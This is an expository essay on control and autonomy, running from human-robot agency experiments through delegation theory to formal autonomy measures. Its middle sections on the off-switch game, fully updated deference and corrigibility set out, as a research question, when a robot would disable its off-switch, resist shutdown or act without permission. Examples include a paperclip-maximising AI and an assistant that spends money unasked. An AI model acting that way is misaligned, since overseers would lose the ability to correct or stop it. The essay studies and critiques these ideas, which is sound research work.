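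The professional's robot has no autonomy, but people expected to feel no more in control of it than of the fully autonomous one. They had lost control to another person instead of to a machine. Yang and colleagues conclude that people can keep much of their sense of agency with an autonomous robot if they program it themselves. But the description of that robot also said that the user could take over with a controller, so it isn't clear how much of the effect came from programming it. The participants were all under 35 and never used the robots.

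Participants wanted more control over the robot for some jobs than for others. For watering plants or fetching the post, most of them preferred a robot that worked alone. For making a snack for a child with allergies, they overwhelmingly preferred to steer the robot themselves.

### Endorsing what one does

Psychologists who study motivation use "autonomy" in another sense. In self-determination theory, developed by Richard Ryan and Edward Deci, autonomy is one of three basic psychological needs, along with competence and relatedness (connection with other people). *Human Autonomy and Sense of Agency in Human-Robot Interaction* (Glawe, Schmeckel and colleagues, 2025) explains it as the experience of acting willingly, in ways one endorses and that fit who one is. Its opposite is feeling pressured or in conflict with oneself, so someone who needs or obeys other people can still be autonomous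 in this sense.

A person can feel autonomous under clear direction. Glawe and colleagues give the example of a trusted employer who recognises and shares employees' goals but is still clear about what they must do. A courier whose firm dictates every turn has little self-directedness, but has autonomy in Ryan and Deci's sense if they think the route keeps lorries away from a school and are glad to follow it. A courier who chooses every turn but hates the job may have self-directedness without this kind of autonomy.

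People can accept a good deal of control without feeling diminished if they endorse it. Their endorsement doesn't show that they govern themselves, because it may be based on a lie. For example, a courier may willingly accept night shifts because the firm falsely said that everyone works nights in the first year.

Mol and colleagues based their autonomy question on self-determination theory and think their results support it. When the robot moved the tool and the person only pressed, people reported little autonomy, a lot of frustration and low satisfaction. But supervisors reported just as little autonomy, and they had the lowest median frustration and rated the system second best for usefulness and satisfaction. Low autonomy alone therefore can't explain why the first arrangement was so unpleasant. A more likely reason is that people had to work hard along a path someone else had set, whereas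 supervisors barely had to exert themselves. Participants rated the statement that they had "a high level of autonomy", and may well have taken it to be about who made the decisions rather than whether they endorsed what they were doing. The questionnaire is new, and Mol and colleagues urge caution about it.

Glawe and colleagues reviewed 22 studies of people with robots and found no consistent effect on autonomy or the sense of agency. In one study, introducing robots at work reduced people's autonomy in repetitive jobs but had positive effects in jobs with social or computer-based tasks. In another, workers reported more autonomy when a robot helped as needed than when it helped constantly or not at all. Researchers who study autonomy in Ryan and Deci's sense mostly use questionnaires, while those who study the sense of agency mostly use binding, and Glawe and colleagues found no work that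 connects the two. So it is still unknown whether people must feel that they are the agents of their actions in order to endorse them.

### Control without the feeling

At the third level in the flight experiment, the computer chose and set the new heading, but the aircraft didn't turn until the participant pressed the button. Participants still had the final say, but they had a weaker sense of having caused the manoeuvre than when they set the heading themselves.

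The mismatch is clearer in another of Chen and Zhang's balloon experiments, in which the computer did all the pumping and the 43 students could stop it at any moment. The conditions differed only in how the pumping began. With no automation, students could press any key at any time to start it. At the next level the computer specified the key, then it also specified the time, and at the highest level the pumping started by itself. Felt control fell at each step, from 5.1 to 4.6, 4.1 and 3.8 out of 7, although the students always had the same control over when to stop, and so over the risk.

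Losing the feeling of control may have changed how the students behaved. They stopped after 21.7 pumps on average when they could choose when to start but not which key to press, and after 20.5 when the pumping started by itself. Chen and Zhang conclude that felt control fully accounts for the effect of automation on risk-taking. But the students rated their feeling of control after each round, so a long and profitable round may have made them feel more in control, rather than the feeling leading them to pump for longer.

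*What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* describes an experiment in which people felt less agency when they received coercive instructions than when they chose freely. The people who gave the instructions also felt less agency than when they acted themselves. One person can therefore control what another does without either feeling fully in control of it.

The difference between feeling in control and having control could be a problem for anyone who supervises machines. Ueda and colleagues link the sense of agency to feelings of responsibility and regret. A dispatcher who approves a hundred robot routes a day may not feel that they decided any of them, even though no robot can leave without their approval.

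### The feeling without control

People can also feel more in control without gaining any control. *Leveraging human agency to improve confidence and acceptability in human-machine interactions* (2022), an earlier paper from Vantrepotte's group, describes an experiment in which people had to avoid obstacles and the computer imposed the direction in some trials. When the computer also displayed its confidence in its choice, people's sense of agency partly recovered and they found the system more acceptable, even though they still had no say in the direction.

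Information can restore real control when people are able to use it. *Agency modulates interactions with automation technologies* reports two experiments in which operators supervising a simulated aircraft received messages about what the system was about to do. The messages improved the operators' performance and their acceptance of the system. Glawe and colleagues describe a study of delivery robots in which showing people the robot's predicted path raised their sense of agency, presumably because they could walk around the robot. Their sense of agency fell when they were shown the path the robot predicted they would take, although they were just as free to go another way.

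A designer who wants people to feel in control can explain the machine's decisions or, with more effort, let people change them. A survey of how users feel may not show which one the designer chose.

### How software steers its users

Some programs are rewarded according to what their users do, which gives them an incentive to steer those users. AIhub's *AI and human autonomy* (2020) summarises a 2018 account of such programs by Christopher Burr, Nello Cristianini and James Ladyman. A video recommender, for example, may be rewarded for clicks, so it selects the videos that a particular user is most likely to click on. Burr and his co-authors distinguish four ways such programs interact with users: trading, nudging, coercion and deception.

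If we take these words in their ordinary senses, the experiments suggest which ones leave the feeling of control intact. This is an inference, because none of the experiments tested recommenders.

Trading offers the user something in return, such as a discount for an email address. The user should feel in control, and that feeling is accurate if they can easily refuse.

Nudging changes how options are presented without removing any, for instance by putting one video at the top of the list. The user still picks a video and gets the one they picked, so the comparator model predicts no loss in the feeling of control. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* also cites an experiment in which people felt more agency when they had more alternatives, and a nudge does not change that number.

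Coercion attaches a penalty to refusal or makes it impossible. For example, an app might not open until the user shares their location. In experiments, coercive instructions and a lack of alternatives both reduced people's sense of agency, so the user will probably notice this kind of steering.

Deception works by creating false beliefs. A booking site might claim that only one room is left when there are forty. The user hurries to book, gets the room they expected and has no reason to doubt that they were in control. A reader who clicks on a misleading headline, by contrast, discovers the deception on opening the article, after the site has already gained a click.

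The feeling of control is therefore a fairly good alarm for coercion and a poor one for nudging and deception.

A recommender that can only influence each user can still control how a large group behaves in total. Suppose moving a video to the top of the list raises the share of users who click on it from 2 to 3 per cent. The recommender can't make any particular user click, but if a million users decide independently, the number of clicks rises from about 20,000 to about 30,000, give or take a few hundred. The recommender can steer the total quite precisely while nearly every user feels, with some justification, that the choice was their own.

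Programs that learn from clicks can also create feedback loops. Burr and his co-authors warn that a program may steer people away from what benefits them, learn from the result and steer them further, as in addictive and compulsive behaviour. Someone who sat down to watch one video and is still watching at two in the morning may have pressed play every time and got what they expected, so their sense of agency can be intact throughout. But if they don't endorse how they are spending the night, they lack autonomy in Ryan and Deci's sense.

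## How agents accept control and what it does to their autonomy

A courier who signs a contract knowingly accepts some control, unlike people whom a video recommender steers without their agreement. Software agents can do something similar to the courier when they take on a task. How much autonomy they keep depends on how much the other party has specified and on why they accept.

### Taking on a task

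In *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*, by Falcone and Castelfranchi, one party, A, delegates a task to another, B, when A needs or likes something B does and makes it part of A's plan. The task is a pair τ = (α, g), where α is an action and g is its result. B adopts the task when B has the goal because A has it, and only for as long as A does.

An agent can take on a task that nobody delegated to it, and can also be delegated a task it hasn't accepted. For example, a dispatcher might send a delivery robot out behind a snowplough and count on the plough's driver to clear the road, even though the driver has never heard of the robot and has accepted nothing. Falcone and Castelfranchi call this weak delegation. In strict delegation, the two agents have an agreement. The agent doing the task knows the other is relying on it, commits to the task and intends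 to do it for the other.

A dispatcher can give a robot a closed task by specifying every turn, or an open one by saying "get this to the harbour" and letting the robot choose the route. A task can also be open about whether and when to act. "Go if it's safe" requires the robot to work out what counts as safe, while "go if it's above freezing" requires little more than reading a thermometer.

A client may leave a task open to save effort, but Falcone and Castelfranchi think a more basic reason is that the client doesn't know enough to specify it fully. The dispatcher doesn't know which street flooded ten minutes ago, so complete instructions could easily be wrong. They add that some openness is unavoidable with any autonomous agent, because it has to monitor and adjust its own movements. If a task is both open and only part of a larger plan, there may be nobody who knows the whole plan. For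 example, the dispatcher doesn't know the route of a robot that hasn't been told its parcel contains the rings for a wedding at three o'clock.

B's autonomy from A grows as A specifies less, leaves more decisions to B and does less of the checking. Falcone and Castelfranchi call this checking "control", but it is only one part of control, finding out what happened. The dispatcher can check that the parcel arrived, ask the robot or the harbour office to confirm it, or not check at all.

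### Reinterpreting the task

Accepting a task doesn't always mean doing exactly what the client said. If a dispatcher asks a courier to take a parcel to the harbour office by the coast road, the courier might deliver it by a different road. Falcone and Castelfranchi distinguish five levels of help.

| Level | What the delegate does | The courier |
|---|---|---|
| Literal help | Exactly what the client asked | Takes the parcel by the coast road |
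| Overhelp | More than the client asked, within the client's plan | Also brings back a parcel that was waiting there |
| Critical help | Achieves the result but changes the plan | Takes the hill road because the coast road is flooded |
| Critical overhelp | Changes the plan and does more | Takes the hill road and brings back the other parcel |
| Hyper-critical help | Serves an interest the client overlooked, instead of completing the task | Leaves the parcel at the depot because it is leaking acid |

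Both sides can adjust the delegate's autonomy. A courier who doesn't know the hill road can ask for directions, and so take on less autonomy than the dispatcher offered. The dispatcher can give more or less detailed instructions next time. Falcone and Castelfranchi connect this with trust, which they think varies from one part of a task to another. A dispatcher who trusts a robot's navigation but not its judgement of ice can let it choose the route and still decide whether it goes out in January.

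Usually nobody minds the extra initiative, since clients tend to expect it. But sometimes the parties have to negotiate. The courier on the hill road may miss a colleague who was waiting on the coast road with the key to the office, or the dispatcher may know that the hill road is closed too. The parties can also disagree about authority even when the new plan works perfectly. The dispatcher may agree that the hill road was quicker and still object that couriers are not entitled to change the route.

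Authority matters for AI agents as well. Suppose a user asks an assistant to find a flight, and it buys a ticket because the price is about to rise. The user may welcome the lower price but still object that the assistant had no permission to spend money.

Falcone and Castelfranchi accept that the better an agent is at solving problems and choosing between plans, the less quickly and passively it obeys, and the more likely it is to produce something the client didn't expect. The client loses some control over the details of how a parcel reaches the harbour, for example, but not over whether it arrives.

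Their account deliberately leaves out delegates with goals of their own. It covers a courier who takes the hill road to save time, but not one who takes it because a friend runs a café there.

### Pressure, correction and trust

Castelfranchi and Falcone's "Trust and Control" (2000) deals with delegates who might let the client down. It distinguishes two kinds of control by purpose. The first is meant to prevent violations and mistakes by putting pressure on the delegate. The second is meant to limit the damage afterwards by correcting the course of events.

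A tracker in a courier's van can work as both pressure and correction. It works as pressure if the courier knows about it and skips the café as a result. It works as correction if the courier goes to the café anyway and the dispatcher sees this and sends a second van. Pressure only works on someone who cares about the consequences, but it can work even if the dispatcher never looks at the screen. Somebody has to look at the screen for correction to work, though the driver could be a robot that doesn't know it is being tracked.

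Castelfranchi and Falcone argue that control often takes the place of trust in the delegate, but that the client still needs enough trust in the whole arrangement, including the controls. A dispatcher might not let a new courier carry medicine alone on the first day, but would with a tracker in the van and a second driver on call. These controls raise the dispatcher's trust in the arrangement and give the courier more to do. They can also raise trust in the courier personally, if the tracker makes the courier more careful.

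Control can also lower trust by making the delegate less reliable. Suppose a firm puts a camera in the cab of a courier who has worked there for twenty years. The courier takes it as an insult, stops phoning in about floods and does the bare minimum. Failures rise from 2 trips in 100 to 12. Even if the camera lets the firm rescue four of every five failed trips, 2.4 trips in 100 now end badly, so the firm is worse off than before. The dispatcher is right to trust the courier less, even though the camera caused the problem.

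So more control doesn't reliably mean less autonomy, even between the same two people. The new courier gets a wider job because of the tracker, while the old one keeps the same job but is less willing to use the freedom it allows.

### Odysseus at the mast

People sometimes ask others to control them. In Homer's *Odyssey*, the Sirens' song lures sailors to their deaths. Odysseus wants to hear it and live, so he has his crew put wax in their ears and tie him to the mast. He tells them in advance to tie him tighter if he begs them to let him go. When he begs, they tighten the ropes. He can hardly move for a short time, but he hears the song and survives.

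Odysseus gave up some freedom of movement, but on the whole he kept his autonomy. He chose to be tied up for a purpose of his own. He had good reason to expect that the song would make him want something he would regret, and that he would learn nothing from it about whether that thing was a good idea. The crew used their power over him only to carry out his plan, then untied him.

Ulysses would have lost his autonomy if the crew had sailed to a slave market while he was tied up, even though he had agreed to the ropes. If he had seen a reef ahead, his wish to change course would have come from new information, but the crew, with wax in their ears, would have assumed he was shouting because of the song. Binding oneself works best when one can tell in advance which changes of mind to ignore.

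Binding one's future self is harder to defend as self-government when the commitment spans a lifetime. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines a young Russian socialist who expects to inherit large estates and wants to give the land to the peasants. He fears that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He also makes her promise to refuse if he changes his mind. But the older man may come to disagree with his younger self after years of clear thought, and then the document looks less like self-government and more like one person controlling another. It isn't clear that his wife would better serve his autonomy by keeping her promise.

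### Accepting under threat

A courier who gives the van keys to a man with a gun also accepts control. Handing them over is probably the sensible choice, and the courier has much more physical freedom than Odysseus tied to the mast. But the gunman has removed the courier's option of keeping both the van and their life, and did so for his own purposes.

Odysseus also removed an option, so losing an option can't explain why some control reduces autonomy. A penalty can't explain it either. Suppose a smoker gives a friend £500 to donate to a political party the smoker hates if she ever smokes again. The threat she has arranged against herself helps her do what she has decided to do. If her employer imposed the same penalty without asking her, it would be just as good for her lungs but worse for her autonomy.

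Asking people how they feel at the time doesn't settle it either. In self-determination theory, autonomy means willingly endorsing what one does. Odysseus endorses the ropes before the song and presumably afterwards, but not while he is pleading with the crew to untie him. The courier never endorses the robbery, even when handing over the keys calmly.

The two kinds of acceptance also differ in how long they last. In Falcone and Castelfranchi's terms, B adopts a goal only for as long as A has it, but the courier under threat obeys only while the gun is there, so the gunman has to keep watching. An employee who shares the firm's aim of getting medicine to patients will probably carry on when the tracker breaks.

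Many cases fall between offers and threats, such as a courier who accepts night shifts because only one firm in town is hiring. The firm is making an offer that leaves the courier better off. But if the firm caused the shortage by driving its rivals out of business, the offer looks more like a threat.

### The off-switch game

A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) work out when a robot would do better to let a human switch it off. Their robot aims to benefit a human but is uncertain what the human wants. It can act immediately without consulting the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

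Suppose the delivery robot could save an hour by cutting through a private garden. By its estimate, this is worth +10 to the dispatcher with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2, since the dispatcher may have promised the owner to keep robots out. Switching off is worth 0. If the dispatcher never makes a mistake, the options are worth:

- acting: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4
- switching off: 0
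- waiting: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

The robot does best by waiting, because the dispatcher stops it only when the shortcut would do harm. In general, if U is the value of the action and the human always chooses correctly, the gain from waiting over the next best option is

Δ = min{ E[U | U > 0] · P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] · P(U < 0) }

The first term is the benefit the human allows, and the second is the harm the human prevents. Here they are 8 and 4, so Δ is 4. The gain is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot assigns some probability to both a good and a bad result.

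This works only because the human's decision gives information about the action's value. If lightning struck the off-switch half the time, whether or not the garden was a good idea, waiting would be worth only half of 4.

People do make mistakes, of course. If the dispatcher makes the wrong decision at a rate e, whether the shortcut is good or bad, waiting is worth

0.8(1 − e) × 10 + 0.2e × (−20) = 8 − 12e

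Waiting is worth more than 4 only while e is below 1/3. If the dispatcher is wrong a quarter of the time, waiting is worth 5, so the robot should still ask. The robot should act if the dispatcher is wrong half the time, because waiting is then worth only 2.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic model in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The human allows an action worth U to them with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means a less reliable human. If β is 5, the dispatcher wrongly blocks the good shortcut about 12 per cent of the time and allows the bad one about 2 per cent of the time, so waiting is worth about 7.

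"The Off-Switch Game" argues that a machine should not always defer to people. It gives the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. Offering the toddler a big red off-switch would be irresponsible, because the car's task is clear and the toddler's judgement is poor.

When the delivery robot waits, it has less self-directedness over the shortcut, because the dispatcher makes the final decision. But its own aim is better served, much as Odysseus's was, although a designer gave the robot that aim. If autonomy means that nobody retains authority over an agent, as Ferreira defines it, the robot isn't autonomous whether it waits or not.

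However, the dispatcher's control depends on the robot's estimate of e. If that estimate rises above 1/3, the robot stops waiting and cuts through the garden. A halt button that the robot can't disable gives the dispatcher more secure control, because it works whatever the robot calculates.

### What happens as the robot becomes certain

The incentive to wait shrinks as the robot learns. Let p be the robot's probability that the shortcut is good, with the same +10 and −20 as before. As long as acting is better than switching off, waiting is better still when

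20(1 − p)(1 − e) > 10pe

The left side is the harm the dispatcher is expected to prevent, and the right side is the benefit the dispatcher is expected to block by mistake. As p approaches 1, the left side approaches zero.

| Probability that the shortcut is good | Acting | Waiting for a faultless human | Gain from waiting | Error rate above which the robot acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 4 | 33% |
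| 90% | 7 | 9 | 2 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 0.2 | 2% |
| 99.9% | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.02 | 0.2% |

Asking also takes the dispatcher's time. At 99 per cent, asking even a faultless dispatcher isn't worthwhile if that time is valued at more than 0.2. *The Oversight Game* (2025) examines when to use limited human oversight.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that keeping the robot very uncertain makes it less useful. In their simulations, the robot creates the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and extra uncertainty reduces that value more when the robot has more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the result as a fine balance, because a robot that is too uncertain keeps stopping to ask.

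Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, shows that even a small chance of human error can make it better for an agent to act without asking. In one example, an assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob estimates that the booking's value to Alice is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking immediately is worth 40 on average, and asking first would be worth 40.5 if Alice never erred. If the chance of a misleading answer is more than about 1.2 per cent, Rob does better to book without asking. An error rate that high is plausible, because Alice might mumble, lie or be wrong about what she wants.

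Neth also distinguishes deferring from learning. If the error rate is 2 per cent, Rob loses nothing by listening to Alice, but he would book the hotel whatever she said. Neth adds that some agents may not value information, for example if their decision rule gives extra weight to the worst case and so to the risk of misleading evidence.

Another problem is that the human may know less than the robot. *The Oversight Game* cites work by Garber and colleagues in which private information can lead even an agent with the right goals to resist shutdown. Suppose the robot detects a gas leak on the road and turns into the garden to avoid it. This looks like a fault to a dispatcher who can't detect the gas, so the dispatcher is most likely to stop the robot when it most needs to leave the road.

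### Learning first and deferring never

Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, an article on a wiki about AI alignment, gives a reason why a robot might not defer to people even while it is still uncertain about what they want. The robot may do better to avoid being switched off, learn what people want by watching them, and then act on what it has learned.

In the garden example, suppose the robot could disable its switch, watch the dispatcher for a while without losing anything, and learn for certain whether the shortcut is good. It would then take the shortcut only if it was good. This policy is worth 8, the same as waiting for a faultless dispatcher and more than waiting for one who ever makes mistakes. So the robot has a reason to disable the switch now, while it is still only 80 per cent sure. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognise this limitation of their model, in which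 the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about what the human wants.

If the robot has correctly learned what the dispatcher wants, this might do little harm, but it becomes a problem when the designers have given the robot a faulty way of learning. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a blog post, imagines an AI that aims to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour and is uncertain only about the colour. Once it asks and someone answers red, it has no further use for human advice.

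Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the off-switch paper, replies in the same post that the argument understates the progress in having machines search for human values. A method for finding an answer can be much easier to write down than the answer itself. For example, a proven algorithm for finding the square root of a trillion-digit number is a real advance on guessing. Russell also maintains that the AI would let people switch it off, for the reasons in the original paper.

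Eliezer Yudkowsky, who works on AI risk at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, agrees that a rule for learning human preferences is probably far simpler than a list of them. But he argues that learning preferences doesn't make an AI easier to switch off if the rule leads it to the wrong ones, and that people don't need an off switch if the rule is perfect.

Even an AI that accepts that its way of learning might be flawed may not defer to humans. Arbital argues against relying on a version of this idea. A human's decision is worth waiting for only if it carries information about what is good, and the AI can try to get that information without leaving the human in charge. If some uncertainty remains that no evidence could remove, the AI acts on the average of the possibilities, as if it had a fixed goal.

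This is a strong objection to relying on uncertainty alone, but how much it matters in practice depends on the machine. Disabling a switch usually has some downside for the robot. If that downside reduces the value of disabling it by 1, learning first is worth 7, and waiting is better as long as the dispatcher's error rate is below 1/12. The objection is much more worrying for a system that reads people well and can easily get round its switch than for a delivery robot that gets an answer in two seconds.

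Other researchers want corrigibility (willingness to accept correction or shutdown) that doesn't depend on uncertainty. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the off-switch result assumes an agent already trying to serve a human's interests, which is hard to achieve. It offers a way to modify any goal so that the agent accepts shutdown. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), by Nayebi, proves that a small set of utilities can guarantee corrigibility in a version of the game where the human and the machine see different things. According to *The Oversight Game*, this approach ranks values so that higher ones always take priority over lower ones. If keeping the switch usable ranks above delivering parcels, the robot leaves the switch alone even when it is 99.9 per cent sure about the garden.

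Such a guarantee brings back the problem of the toddler. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) therefore defines the problem relative to particular circumstances, because people may want different shutdown behaviour in different cases. It also drops an earlier requirement that agents not cause shutdown requests, since an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe might do well to encourage one. Somebody still has to specify the circumstances, and this is as difficult as it was for Odysseus's crew to tell whether he was warning them about a reef or was affected by the song.

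### When controlling another agent is bad in itself

Most of this work treats control over machines as a goal. Nyholm (2022), in *A new control problem?*, asks when complete control over a robot or AI system would be unambiguously good. Complete control isn't always good even for safety, since a self-driving car that obeyed a passenger shouting "stop" on a motorway could cause a pile-up.

He is mainly interested in whether control can be good or bad apart from its results. Many philosophers value self-control for its own sake, as a part of virtue or of personal autonomy. But trying to control another adult who should count as one's equal seems bad in itself, and slavery is the extreme case.

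Nyholm suggests that some AI systems are extensions of the people who use them. If hospital staff use a program to pursue their own goals, controlling it is a form of self-control, and losing control of it is a little like losing control of one's car after drinking too much. At the other extreme, if a machine were a person, its owners would face a dilemma, because giving up control might be dangerous but keeping control might be wrong.

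Nyholm doubts that robots will ever have minds like ours. But he thinks a robot that looks and behaves like a human can still represent a person, so wanting complete control over it is distasteful at best. He contrasts Erica, which the roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro built to look like a woman, with the robot copy Ishiguro made of himself. Ishiguro's control over his own copy might count as a kind of self-control, but most people would probably be uncomfortable if a stranger bought a robot copy of them. Nyholm concludes that engineers should avoid making humanlike robots without a strong reason, such as therapy for autistic children.

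The symbolic argument is the weaker part of Nyholm's case. A ventriloquist has complete control over a dummy that looks and talks like a person, and hardly anyone finds this troubling. How people treat a humanlike robot seems to matter more than its shape. The argument is more convincing when applied to violence against such robots, which he thinks can glamourise violence against people.

The claim about controlling people also needs a qualification. Nyholm already makes exceptions for children, but Odysseus is an adult, and his crew did nothing wrong by keeping him tied to the mast. They controlled him briefly, at his request and for his own purposes. The gunman's control over the courier is bad because it has none of these features.

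Odysseus agreed to be tied up, but he could have refused the ropes and put wax in his own ears, as his crew did. If a machine really were a person, its acceptance of control would be much weaker evidence that the control was compatible with its autonomy, because its maker could have designed it to welcome control. Its agreement might show only that the design had worked.

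## Formal measures of control and autonomy among agents

A robot designed to welcome control and a courier who freely agrees to it may behave identically. A good measure of autonomy would distinguish them and help settle whether more control means less autonomy. Computer scientists have proposed such measures since the 1990s. In *Autonomy control software*, a report on an early workshop, Hexmoor and Desiano (1999) explain why autonomy is hard to measure. A program that monitors a system for errors has an obvious score, the percentage of errors it detects, but most agents are so complex that nobody can be sure which score is right.

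Four questions help to compare the proposals:

- Does the definition make the trade-off true in advance? If so, nobody can use the measure to find out whether there is one.
- Does the score differ between control that an agent accepts and control that somebody imposes on it?
- Does the measure keep dependence apart from control? The delivery robot needs the gate code whoever picks its route.
- Can someone raise the score by trivial means, without giving the agent any more self-government?

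### A share in the decision

Barber and Martin, in *Autonomy of Decision-Makers in Coalitions*, define autonomy separately for each of an agent's goals. An agent's autonomy for a goal is the degree to which the process of deciding how to pursue it is free from intervention by other agents. In their example, a thermostat autonomously keeps a room within a temperature range but doesn't autonomously choose the temperature. People who disagree about whether a thermostat is autonomous are disagreeing about which of these goals matters more.

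Slides with the same title, by Barber, Martin and Graser (2002), place the degree on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0 the agent makes no decisions and obeys a master. In the middle it shares the decisions with other members of a team, and at 1 it plans alone. If the parties decide by voting, a simple formula for agent i's share is

d_i = v_i / (v_1 + v_2 + … + v_n)

where v_i is the number of votes agent i holds and n is the number of agents voting.

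These shares always add up to 1, so the trade-off is true by definition. They are also a poor measure of how much influence each agent has over the result. If the dispatcher has 60 votes on the route and the robot has 40, the robot's degree of autonomy is 0.4, but under majority rule it can never change the result. With three voters holding 49, 49 and 2 votes, any two form a majority, so the voter with 2 votes has as much power as each of the others.

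The definition also leaves out two of the three kinds of intervention that Barber and Martin list. An agent's degree of autonomy falls when other agents take part in deciding what it will do, but not when they change its surroundings or influence its beliefs. If the dispatcher parks vans across seven of the eight routes, or falsely reports that they are flooded, the robot still decides alone and so scores 1, although the dispatcher has in effect chosen the route.

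Barber and Martin want the members of a coalition to agree explicitly on how much autonomy each will have, but the autonomy score doesn't depend on whether they agreed. For example, a courier who takes orders for an afternoon, whether voluntarily or at gunpoint, scores 0.

The measure separates control from dependence by leaving dependence out. For example, the robot's need for the gate code doesn't affect its share in choosing the route. But the score is easy to raise by trivial means. A designer can give the robot the only vote on a choice with one option, or add a goal nobody else cares about, such as deciding when to flash a lamp.

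The notation Barber and her colleagues use is more informative than the score. It describes each arrangement as a triple (D, G, C), where the agents in D decide how to achieve the goals in G and the agents in C carry out the resulting tasks. When the dispatcher takes over the route to the harbour, the robot is no longer in D but stays in C. A hermit who plans alone and a dispatcher who commands forty robots both score 1, but C contains only the hermit in the first case and the forty robots in the second.

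Martin and Barber (2006), in *Adaptive decision-making frameworks for dynamic multi-agent organizational change*, treat making decisions and having authority over others as separate, and let agents change both while a system is running. In the system they tested, no single arrangement was best in every situation, so a high degree of autonomy isn't always worth aiming for.

### Relative and absolute autonomy

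Sviatoslav Brainov and Henry Hexmoor proposed a relative measure in 2001. It treats autonomy as a matter of degree between an agent and some particular influence on it, such as a user or another agent, and compares how the agent performs with and without that influence. A simple measure of this type is a ratio:

R = performance without the other party / performance with it

If a robot delivers 60 parcels a day alone and 80 with a dispatcher's directions, R is 0.75.

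This ratio has the advantage of specifying who the agent is autonomous *from*. It also doesn't assume a trade-off, but that is because it hardly measures control. A dispatcher might dictate every turn and always happen to pick the route the robot would have taken. The robot would perform the same with or without the dispatcher, so R would be 1. The ratio mostly measures how much the robot benefits from help, and it goes up when the help gets worse. If the firm replaces the dispatcher with a worse one whose directions cut deliveries to 40 a day, R doubles to 1.5.

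Hexmoor's absolute autonomy (2002) is an agent's liberty over its own preferences, without reference to another party. He links it closely to power and argues that when agents with similar autonomy and power form a group, being in the group changes how much of each they have. He illustrates this with task allocation.

A group can reduce each member's liberty while giving all of them some power. Suppose three couriers all dislike night shifts, and each could turn them down by giving up a day's pay. They form a group and agree to take turns. Each now has to work nights every third week, whatever they would prefer, but together they can insist on double pay.

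Absolute autonomy doesn't have to fall when somebody takes control. If a dispatcher takes over a robot's route, the robot's preferences may stay the same. It is hard to tell how free an agent's preferences are, because that depends on where they came from as well as what they are now. If the measure ignores their origin, a robot designed to like taking orders could score as highly as one that came to like it through experience. A program that picks new preferences at random every morning would have a lot of freedom over them, but it would hardly be governing itself.

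### Autonomy with regard to an attribute

Sanchis (2007), in *Autonomy with regard to an Attribute*, defines autonomy separately for each attribute, and an agent either has it or does not. An attribute is a simple, well-defined property, such as the ability to move between computers or copy itself. An agent is autonomous with regard to an attribute if it has several policies for using it, can choose among them non-deterministically, and can change policy while running.

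Sanchis built an agent that travelled around a network of Linux computers, recorded who was logged in on each one, and emailed the results to its user. It could either hop to a random computer or make a planned circular tour. The agent first selected one of these policies by a fixed rule. It then used a random draw to determine whether to keep that policy, switch to the random hop, or cancel movement, which ended the program.

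Sanchis includes the random draw so that someone who understands the fixed rule can't steer the agent by controlling the rule's inputs. Without the fixed rule, the agent would behave chaotically, and Sanchis wouldn't call it autonomous.

Unpredictability makes an agent harder to control, but it doesn't make the agent self-governing. Suppose the dispatcher's instruction sets the delivery robot's route, and a random draw then keeps that route on 998 trips in 1,000, picks another route on one, and cancels the remaining trip. The robot counts as autonomous with regard to its route merely because a random number generator was added, even though the dispatcher's choice almost always stands.

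The definition doesn't refer to any other agent, so it can't capture whether the robot accepted the dispatcher's instructions or needs the gate code.

### Eight kinds of autonomy

In *A Taxonomy of Autonomy in Multiagent Organisation*, Schillo and Fischer (2004) argue that autonomy doesn't fit on a single scale. They study groups of agents that outsiders can treat as one agent, and list eight kinds of autonomy that a member can lose. For example, an agent without planning autonomy relies on another to make its plans, and one without representational autonomy has another speak for it. Deontic autonomy is freedom from other agents' permissions, orders and prohibitions, and exit autonomy is the ability to leave the group.

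Schillo and Fischer's list distinguishes a robot that lacks a gate code from one that has the code but isn't allowed to use it. They call both conditions dependence, but the first robot loses resource autonomy and the second loses deontic autonomy. They define each kind of autonomy as the absence of the matching dependence, so authority over an agent reduces its deontic autonomy by definition.

Their model also comes closest to dealing with acceptance. Authority begins when an agent decides, while the system is running, to let another have power over it, and members agree to their commitments when they join a group. The model therefore doesn't cover the gunman who robs the courier, but it does distinguish agreements an agent can leave from those it can't, such as a courier's agreement to take orders with a week's notice and an agreement to take them for life. The rules may dissolve a group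 after one task, let any member end it, require a fee or a period of notice, or allow no way out.

Being able to leave is useful but not conclusive evidence that an agent still accepts control. Odysseus deliberately gave up his exit autonomy when he had himself tied to the mast. A firm could give its couriers a right to resign that costs more than any of them could pay, which would add an entry to the list without giving them a real choice.

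The main drawback of the approach is that it often can't rank agents. If one agent can leave but can't plan, and another can plan but can't leave, the taxonomy doesn't determine which is more autonomous. Leaving them unranked may be right, but it is little help to an engineer who wants a numerical measure of autonomy.

### The share of behaviours that succeed

Goodrich, Adams and Scheutz (2021), in *Autonomy Reconsidered*, start from what an agent can achieve without help. They specify a task by listing the possible states of the world, the starting states, the goal states, how the world changes and a time limit. A trajectory is a sequence of states that can result from the robot's program within that limit. The robot's behaviour potential, BP, is the set of all such trajectories from any state, and its success potential, SP, is the subset that reach a goal. Fulfilment is the ratio of their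 sizes:

fulfilment = |SP| / |BP|

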